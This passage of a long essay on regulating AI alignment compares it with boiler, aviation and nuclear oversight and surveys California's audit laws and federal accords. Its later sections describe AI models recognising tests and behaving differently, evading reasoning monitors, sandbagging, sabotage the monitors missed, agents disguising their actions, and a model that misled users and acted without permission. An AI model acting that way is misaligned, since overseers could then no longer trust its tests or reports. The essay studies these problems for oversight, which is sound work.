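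The hardest problem is candour, because a useful report covers what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, and plaintiffs want the same information. California's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. METR's investigators admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting choices, although they stand by their conclusions. Legislators could protect reports from use in court, as aviation law partly does, but each protection weakens the kind of liability that gave British boiler owners a reason to buy insurance and inspection.

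One compromise would protect the act of reporting but leave companies liable for the damage, though it would still depend on the company's account of events. After the July attack, METR called for independent root cause investigations to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry might take weeks or months. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory reporting combined with the power to investigate, because she considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient. That power would let an investigator ask questions about safeguards and planned repairs, which OpenAI's agreement with METR had ruled out.

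## Who would write and enforce a code for AI alignment?

An investigator with the powers Arnold wants could establish what a developer did, but would still need a rule to judge it by. For boilers, buildings and aircraft, committees wrote the rules, and officials could reject products that didn't meet them.

When Massachusetts created its Board of Boiler Rules in 1907, it made the state's chief boiler inspector the chair and gave one seat each to boiler makers, users, insurers and operators. ASME later drew on the same groups. Each group employed or trained people who understood boilers, so if a maker claimed that a seam was safe, another member could usually tell whether that was true.

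The International Code Council, which writes building codes, leaves the final vote to its governmental members, while in aviation RTCA's committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators work by consensus. ASME and the Council also revise their codes on a fixed schedule. These procedures give inspectors definite rules to enforce, and inspectors can withhold a stamp, permit or certificate.

### The candidates

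Several organisations could plausibly write a code for AI alignment. The table shows who controls each one, how closely its published work relates to alignment, and who has to follow that work.

| Body | Who decides | Closest work to an alignment code | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (Europe) | National standards bodies | Draft standards on risk management, human oversight and robustness | Nobody, but EU law will presume that firms meeting approved standards comply |
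| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (international) | National standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Nobody, unless a customer or a law asks for it |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (US) | Government staff | Tests of models | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Papers on testing and on company safety frameworks | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | Alignment research and outline safety cases | Nobody |
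| Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Their own staff | Tests for deception and sabotage | Nobody |

The two formal committees have voting rules but have written little about alignment. In the international one, a draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating countries approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The United States and China both take part, which could matter if developers complain that a code handicaps them against foreign rivals. But its standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses impacts and keeps records, so a developer could be certified under it while selling a model that deceives its testers.

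The European Commission asked for standards to support the EU's AI Act by April 2025, but the European committee writing them missed the date. The first draft to reach public comment, that October, dealt with quality management. In November the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's duties, partly because the standards weren't ready. The drafts are also meant for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but a frontier model can misbehave in a laboratory long before anyone puts it to such uses.

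The government institutes and private evaluators know far more about alignment. The UK institute funds alignment research and has published outlines of the argument a developer might make to show that a model is honest. Apollo Research tests whether models will pursue hidden goals. But these groups don't hold votes among the affected parties, and developers can refuse to work with them. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also depends mostly on voluntary agreements.

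The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has the engineers to write a code. But all its members develop AI, so it would struggle to meet the Office of Management and Budget's requirement that no single interest dominate a consensus body.

The federal government has meanwhile moved away from open procedure. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August to end confusion about the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy that they couldn't see the rules. A private rulebook may help officials and companies speak frankly, but an agency can't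 incorporate it by reference, and outsiders can't point out its mistakes.

### California's auditors

California has gone furthest towards creating inspectors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a higher grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state couldn't expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

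From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. Under the rules described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and describe the limitations of each audit. They can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

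An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. The state can remove a dishonest auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but neither law lets the state refuse a model.

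Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and the final text of SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). But another law California passed that month does require independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots (Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*).

A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. An auditor could therefore spend much of an audit checking whether a company followed its own framework. This is useful because companies do break their own rules, but the auditor has no common code to apply.

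SB 813 doesn't provide a code either. Organisations that want the higher status propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the state judges whether they are competent. The state must also consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Lawmakers gave these groups no voting rules and didn't ask them to draft a standard.

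A verifier can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This should prevent the crudest corruption, but a company that dislikes one verifier's findings can hire another next year. The makers of Grenfell Tower's insulation could similarly choose what they tested and when.

The bill was once much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves a version under which private bodies approved by the attorney general could have certified models and withdrawn certificates. If a certified model hurt somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In 1838, Congress had instead put the burden of proof on steamboat owners. A later version of the bill would have set up a state commission to develop standards for auditors.

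The final law contains no certificates, no presumption and no commission. A court may treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Mondaq's lawyers find the phrase unclear but think an audit could count in a company's favour.

Business groups argued that even this came too early. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a committee that AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, testified in favour of AB 1405 and compared AI audits to audits of financial statements.

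His comparison is better than it may look. Congress required independent audits of companies selling shares to the public in 1933, but the American accounting profession didn't begin issuing formal bulletins on accounting principles until 1939. In the meantime, auditors relied on custom and judgement, and the demand for audits helped create the standards. But auditors in the 1930s agreed on what a debt was, while AI auditors don't yet agree on how to measure deception.

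### From auditing to refusing

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to implement them faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the criteria for verifiers forward to 1 May 2027 and the auditor registry to 1 December 2027. It also asked for recommendations on stationing verifiers inside the laboratories, having them check companies' safety filings, and testing an emergency off switch.

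*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report published on 16 November, proposes that California set mandatory baseline standards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a model's immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, but the developer could challenge the order in court.

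This would give California the power to refuse, at least in an emergency. It would also leave much of the detailed code to private verifiers who compete for customers, so it matters how they get their work. CalMatters reports that the panel wants the state to consider assigning verifiers to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack, had told state senators in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to keep the laboratories happy so that they would keep working together. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so changing how auditors are paid wouldn't remove that pressure.

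Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators who are there every day should see more than METR and Redwood could in six days, though they may grow close to the people they watch. But a voluntary pledge leaves the company free to choose the evaluator, limit the questions and end the arrangement. Congress took that freedom away from steamboat owners in 1852, when it made inspectors salaried officials.

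The November recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

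### The White House accord

The federal government has instead taken a voluntary route. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page accord titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' promise to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, particularly for hacking, biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that these controls work, and a committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

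The signatories didn't define alignment, and the outside auditor assesses only whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A monitoring system could work as intended and still miss a model that hides its behaviour well. Aviation has a similar gap, because compliance with DO-178C can show that software meets its requirements but not that the requirements are safe.

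Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. No buyer, insurer or independent engineer is guaranteed a seat at those meetings, and nobody has published voting or appeal rules for them. On paper, the arrangement is weaker than the committee Meier asked for in 1903, which would have included all the affected interests.

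The signatories acknowledge that turning their commitments into law may make sense as the technology evolves. A company that has already built the controls, paid an auditor and told its board about the results has less to lose from a law that makes its rivals do the same. Many American boiler makers supported legislation for that reason.

### What stands in the way

The shortage of independent experts is probably the hardest obstacle. Many boiler engineers worked for the factories and railways that bought boilers or the companies that insured them, and had seen boilers fail under their own care. A bank or hospital that buys access to an AI model usually knows nothing about how the developer trained it. Most people who have trained a frontier model work for a handful of companies or recently left one. The UK institute has hired some of them, but it is hard for a government to match the salaries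 those companies offer.

California's panel proposes one partial remedy, a surcharge on auditors' fees to help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Academics with more computing power could learn more about training models. They would still work at a much smaller scale than the companies, and some alignment failures may appear only in the largest models.

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to write and enforce a code among themselves. Rivals can usually agree on how to measure something, but an agreement to produce less, or to release products later, resembles a cartel. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. A private pact to slow AI development would therefore be much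 riskier than a shared test for deception.

Congress reduced this antitrust risk for standards bodies in 2004. A body that notifies the antitrust agencies is now liable only for actual damages for its standards work, not the triple damages Hydrolevel could seek from ASME. To qualify, the body must be open and balanced, hear appeals and decide by consensus. The companies that take part don't get the same protection, but they face much less antitrust risk if a government adopts the standard and requires everyone to follow it.

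Secrecy would hinder even a committee with the right members. Anybody could read the formula for a boiler's shell, but AI developers guard their training methods from competitors and foreign governments. SB 813 lets verifiers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their annual reports if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. California's plan to give regulators unredacted findings would let officials compare companies. But if the committee writing the code can't see those findings, it will have to trust the regulators' conclusions.

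Slow rulemaking is a more familiar problem. SB 813 passed its first committee vote in April 2025, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), and the companion law's ban on unregistered auditors starts in January 2029. Regulating the auditors will therefore take almost four years, before anybody has written a technical rule for them to apply. DO-178C took longer, from 2005 to 2011, but aircraft software still resembled its earlier form when the standard was finished.

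### Could insurers do what they did for boilers?

Boiler insurers set up inspections without waiting for a legislature to require them, and a few firms are trying something similar for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells cover for AI agents that pass tests against its own standard. Other insurers are backing away from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

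One reason for their caution is that a catastrophe at a frontier developer would be a new kind of loss. If six developers operated for five years without one, that would be 30 company-years. By the rule that Ladkin and Littlewood gave for software, an insurer could then say with 95% confidence only that each company's risk is below 3 ÷ 30, or 10% a year. That record is consistent with a yearly risk of 10%, which would make the premium ruinous for the customer, and with one of 0.01%, which might make the premium low enough to ruin the insurer. The record would also understate the future risk if models became more dangerous each year.

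A Victorian insurer with 10,000 boilers could expect about twenty explosions in a decade, even with good inspection, and each destroyed a building or two. A fault in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers could then face a surge of claims like the one after Hurricane Andrew, which bankrupted 11 of them.

Boiler insurers learned mainly from the defects their inspectors recorded, which far outnumbered explosions. The AI equivalent would be a record of times when models broke out of a sandbox, deceived a tester or tried something they had been told not to do. Developers already have many such records, and an insurer could demand to see them before offering a policy. Mandatory incident reports would help insurers compare companies.

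Insurers have covered a new technology without a loss record before. When Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors in the 1950s, insurers pooled their money and offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, an unprecedented sum at the time. They sent their own engineers to inspect the plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added up to $500 million of government cover and capped the operators' total liability. A similar arrangement for AI could bring insurers' inspectors into the laboratories, but it would leave taxpayers or victims with the largest losses.

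Insurers can only write and enforce a code if developers expect to pay for the damage they cause, which is why British boiler insurers lobbied to make owners liable. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may help settle how much developers owe, and its outcome could do more for AI insurance than another year of loss data. Even so, the largest developers might prefer to cover ordinary losses themselves, and no policy can compensate people for the kind of disaster Yudkowsky fears.

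### How a body could form quickly

Some earlier bodies wrote their codes quickly, which is one reason for optimism about an AI alignment code. Massachusetts published detailed boiler rules about a year after passing its boiler law. The fire underwriters published a model building code the year after the Baltimore fire.

The nuclear industry is an even closer precedent. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends teams of experienced operators to inspect one another's plants, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium. Like AI developers, the utilities held most of the expertise and knew that one company's disaster could shut them all down. A federal regulator that could shut plants also backed their self-regulation. The main difference is that most utilities had local monopolies,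 so they lost little by sharing what they knew, while AI developers compete for the same customers.

Europe has shown that a code for frontier models needn't take years. The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk uses, and the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice for those models. They started work in autumn 2024, took comments from about a thousand participants, and published the final code in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding, and the Commission can fine developers that breach them.

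An American body could begin in the same way, with a small board that a state or Congress appoints. It could borrow from the European code, the companies' own frameworks and the October guidance on control incidents. California expects to have criteria for its verifiers by May 2027. Legislators also have some support from developers. OpenAI backed both Californian laws and has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua.

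The board would need members whom the developers don't employ and can't easily mislead. If it copied Massachusetts's five-member board, the government, the developers and perhaps the insurers could each fill a seat. The fourth could go to a company that relies heavily on AI agents, and the fifth to an evaluator such as METR, which would then have to stop working by invitation on the developers' terms. The board could probably agree within a year on rules for containing models, reporting incidents and giving inspectors access. Before it could write rules on alignment itself, it would have to agree on what counts as evidence, and the experts it would consult still disagree about that.

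## Could an inspector tell whether an AI model is aligned?

The hydrostatic test gave boiler inspectors evidence that nobody needed to argue about. If a boiler held water at one and a half times its working pressure, it passed. Four things made the result trustworthy:

1. The inspector didn't rely on the maker's word. He could watch the boiler hold or leak.
2. The test was harsher than service, so a pass left a margin.
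3. The boiler couldn't respond to being tested. Iron carries the same load whether or not an inspector is in the room.
4. The boiler stayed the same afterwards, apart from slow corrosion, which is why inspectors came back every year.

Even boilers met these conditions imperfectly. The test used cold water, so it did not show how iron would hold up when overheated, and the Grover boiler went through a water test in 1891, long before its seam gave way. But a boiler could not detect a test and change its behavior, a possibility inspectors had to consider once products contained software.

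### Volkswagen's test mode

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help to form smog.

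Volkswagen's software could easily recognise the test because a car in a laboratory sits on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so its wheels turn while its steering wheel barely moves. According to the violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A second notice that November covered larger models. The EPA alleged, ScienceBlog reported, that these cars changed their settings exactly one second after the test's initial phases ended.

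The standard for most of the cars in the first notice was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides a mile. A car driven 12,000 miles a year would emit 0.84 kilograms at that limit, and 33.6 kilograms at 40 times the limit. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that roughly 482,000 cars in the United States were affected. If all of them had polluted at 40 times the limit, they would have emitted about 16,000 tonnes a year, compared with about 400 at the limit.

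The regulator also depended on the maker. Under the Clean Air Act, manufacturers themselves certify to the EPA that their cars will meet the standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. More careful laboratory work wouldn't have exposed the cheating, because the cars were clean in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with onboard measuring equipment. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year and confessed only when regulators held up approval of its 2016 diesels.

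Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test mode deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI model could learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it, and inspectors would have no line of code to find.

### Testing how the model behaves

The most obvious way for an inspector to check is to put the model in staged situations where misbehaving would give it an advantage, and count how often it misbehaves. For example, the inspector could give an agent a job that it can't finish within the rules and see whether it breaks them. Anybody with access to the model can run such tests thousands of times.

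The violation count is misleading if the model recognises the tests. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the inspector will see violations in only 0.1% of runs, and if it recognises them all, the inspector will see none. Running more tests would only make the inspector more confident in the wrong violation rate, whereas in aviation the problem was that engineers couldn't run software for long enough to prove it safe.

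Apollo Research and OpenAI measured this recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, in a joint September 2025 study. They gave alignment tests to versions of a model from different points in one run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards success. They counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that somebody might be testing it. The share rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run.

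The researchers also tried to train models not to break rules covertly. In OpenAI's o3, covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. It misbehaved more when the researchers altered its reasoning to treat a situation as real, and less when they altered it to treat the situation as a test. They couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognizing tests.

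Newer models are better still at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the three companies whose models the study compared over time.

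A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. They also found that every judge rated conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, so a careless choice of transcripts can reorder the rankings.

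Models also don't necessarily behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which a model's stated awareness of a test had little effect on its behaviour. In another, researchers compared how readily 25 models complied with requests under different conditions, and found a gap of more than one percentage point in only five. This is reassuring about most models, but five in 25 is a lot of exceptions for an inspector who has to find them.

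A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests when it releases the model. Li and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case from one of Anthropic's 2026 cards, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Counting such mentions gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

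A harsher test is easier for a model to recognize as a test. Inspectors could raise the pressure in a boiler without this problem, but a staged situation with more temptation and higher stakes looks less like ordinary work. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, but it may also misbehave because it sees that nobody will get hurt.

OpenAI researchers have tried to get around this by taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation and found that traces of the original model still affected the ratings. A replayed conversation is also only as demanding as the user's original requests.

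Tests can be milder than real use simply because they are shorter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks, then withdrew it because it failed in ways that pre-release tests hadn't captured. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, a test of 100 steps will catch it about once in a thousand runs, while a job of 10,000 steps will go wrong almost one time in ten.

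AI inspectors do have one advantage over inspectors of boilers, buildings and aircraft, because a model doesn't wear out. An inspector can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file that holds the model's weights and use it later to check that the company is running exactly the same file. But companies replace their models every few months, and the same file can behave very differently when it is given other instructions and tools, as OpenAI found when it repeated the July tests.

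### Reading the model's reasoning

An inspector can also read a model's running notes for signs of bad intent, as METR and Redwood did after the attack on Hugging Face. The notes can reveal a plan that the model considered and dropped, which would never show in its behaviour.

The notes are becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. The system card calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled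 for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it asked the model to hide, and that Astra did better than Sol on its alignment tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the monitor flags only the misbehaviour it detects. If it caught 80% of serious cases with Sol and 40% with Astra, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI may well be right that Astra behaves better, since other tests also suggest this, but the drop in flags would be stronger evidence if monitorability hadn't dropped too.

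The company saw no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company infers that the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since the model would have to write down its plans for harder tasks.

Developers can damage this evidence by training away the signs that monitors look for. OpenAI has therefore proposed hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

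A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning an inspector can read. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped Transformers in Astra. A looped Transformer runs its work through the same layers several times before producing the next word, so it can do more reasoning that doesn't appear in its written output. The experts who objected feared that other companies would copy and extend the method until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra harder to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

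### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to examine a model's internal computations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell apart the activations from two kinds of text, such as tests and real conversations. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study that did this with a version of Meta's Llama, a model whose weights anyone can download. An inspector could use such a probe to see that a model had recognized a test, even if its notes never mentioned one.

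Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs. In a simple version, they average the activations over many tests, average them over many real conversations, and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction, v. They then push the model away from "this is a test":

new activation = old activation − α × v

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who changed a model's activations and found that it then behaved less as if it were being tested and more as it would in real use. Anthropic has run similar experiments on its own models.

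This is the closest anyone has come to giving inspectors something that can't react to being tested. But the altered model isn't the one the company will release, and the change may affect more than the model's ability to recognize tests. If tests tend to use formal language, for instance, v will partly measure formality. An inspector who sees the altered model misbehave has good reason to investigate, but if it behaves well, it may still have recognized the test, only less strongly.

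Probes are also hard to calibrate. An engineer can check a pressure gauge against a known weight. To check a probe that detects deception, researchers need cases where they are sure a model is deceiving somebody, and they mostly create these by telling or training a model to lie. Nobody has a good collection of powerful models that became deceptive on their own, so a probe might detect staged lies well but miss real ones.

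Even an accurate probe would need people to check the transcripts it flags. If ten transcripts in a million involve real deception and the probe is right 99% of the time, it will flag about ten real cases along with 10,000 false alarms. Checking those is still far less work than reading a million transcripts.

An outsider can't do any of this without access to the weights, which the leading companies keep secret. OpenAI has given access to one specialist firm, Goodfire, whose researchers will use these methods to monitor training runs.

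### Auditing the training records

An inspector could also examine how the company trained the model. The records include the training tasks, the code that assigned rewards, and logs of what the engineers changed during training. An inspector could use them to trace a bad habit to its source, such as the task in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for copying a program it was meant to recreate.

A model might behave differently during an inspection, but that wouldn't change the records of its past behaviour. People or agents can alter those records, though, and some of the July agents did try to disguise their actions. OpenAI now recommends keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.

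The number of tasks is a bigger obstacle. Suppose ten tasks in a million reward something dangerous, and an auditor reads 10,000 tasks chosen at random. Each bad task has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the auditor has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of missing all ten. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, the auditor would have to read about 260,000 tasks. Auditors can do better than chance by looking first at tasks with suspiciously high rewards. They can also use AI models to read the rest, but they would then need some reason to trust those models.

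On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the terms quoted by newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can get access to saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and engineers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports.

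OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

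Even with full access, an inspector could not yet tell from training records whether the resulting model is aligned. An aviation auditor, by contrast, can trace a program back to its requirements step by step. Clean training records would rule out some known causes of problems but not others.

### The safety case

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, developers are starting to combine several into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers start with a claim such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe in this use", break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each.

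Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since 1992, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The file that an aircraft maker gives its regulator serves a similar purpose. Aircraft software engineers supply a great deal of evidence, but the standard they follow leaves unstated the argument that this evidence shows the software is safe. An AI developer would have to spell out its safety argument and would have much less evidence to support it.

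Anthropic, which has published outlines of safety cases, thinks it is probably infeasible to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. It says a safety case should still be clear enough to check and ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A complete safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

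According to the Indian Express, developers following the documents would, among other things, clean their training data, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and monitor agents live, with alarms that can pause a run. They would also track how often a model recognises tests and stop if the rate passes a set threshold. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a company would need another argument before using or selling the model.

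OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had made safety cases part of its process by 18 November. According to the post, OpenAI "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it depends heavily on security and sandboxes. A safety case of this sort is an argument that the model couldn't do much damage even if it were misaligned. Inspectors are in a much better position to check that than to check alignment, because they can try to break out of the sandbox.

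Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in a safety case about alignment itself. It concentrates on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the systems its developers use to align and control it. The table adds what an outsider with good access could check and what would remain uncertain.

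| Claim | What an outsider could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Tasks, reward code and logs of changes | Tasks nobody read, and habits learned indirectly |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards it | Repeat the tests on the same version and add new ones | Whether the model recognised the tests |
| The model never attempted it in internal use | Stored transcripts, and whether monitoring covered every use | Attempts that the monitors missed |
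| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Plant known examples and count how many the monitors catch | Whether real cases look like the planted ones |

Of these checks, planting examples is the most like a hydrostatic test, because the inspector knows the right answer in advance. If the inspector plants 60 cases and the monitors catch them all, the inspector can be 95% confident that the monitors miss fewer than one in 20 cases of that type.

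The claims also depend on each other. A company that finds no attempted subversion in its transcripts has learned little if its monitors would have missed such attempts. A safety case that counted the two claims as independent evidence would look stronger than it was.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An independent review later found its safety case full of errors and concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators should try to disprove developers' safety claims as well as confirm them. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

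### What a partial inspection is worth

Boiler explosions fell sharply after Congress required the hydrostatic test along with other precautions, even though the test couldn't find every crack or keep a boiler from running low on water. AI tests can likewise be useful by showing that a model is misaligned, even if they can't prove that a model is aligned.

In September, for example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cites a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Comparing two versions is more dependable than judging one alone, because if both recognise tests about equally often, the resulting error affects both.

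How much a pass lowers the risk depends on how many misaligned models the tests miss. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerously misaligned, and that the tests catch 60% of those and never fail a sound model. Twelve models fail, and 8 of the 88 that pass are misaligned, so a pass cuts the risk from 20% to about 9%. If the misaligned models are good at recognising tests, and only 10% are caught as a result, 18 of the 98 that pass are misaligned, and the risk is still about 18%.

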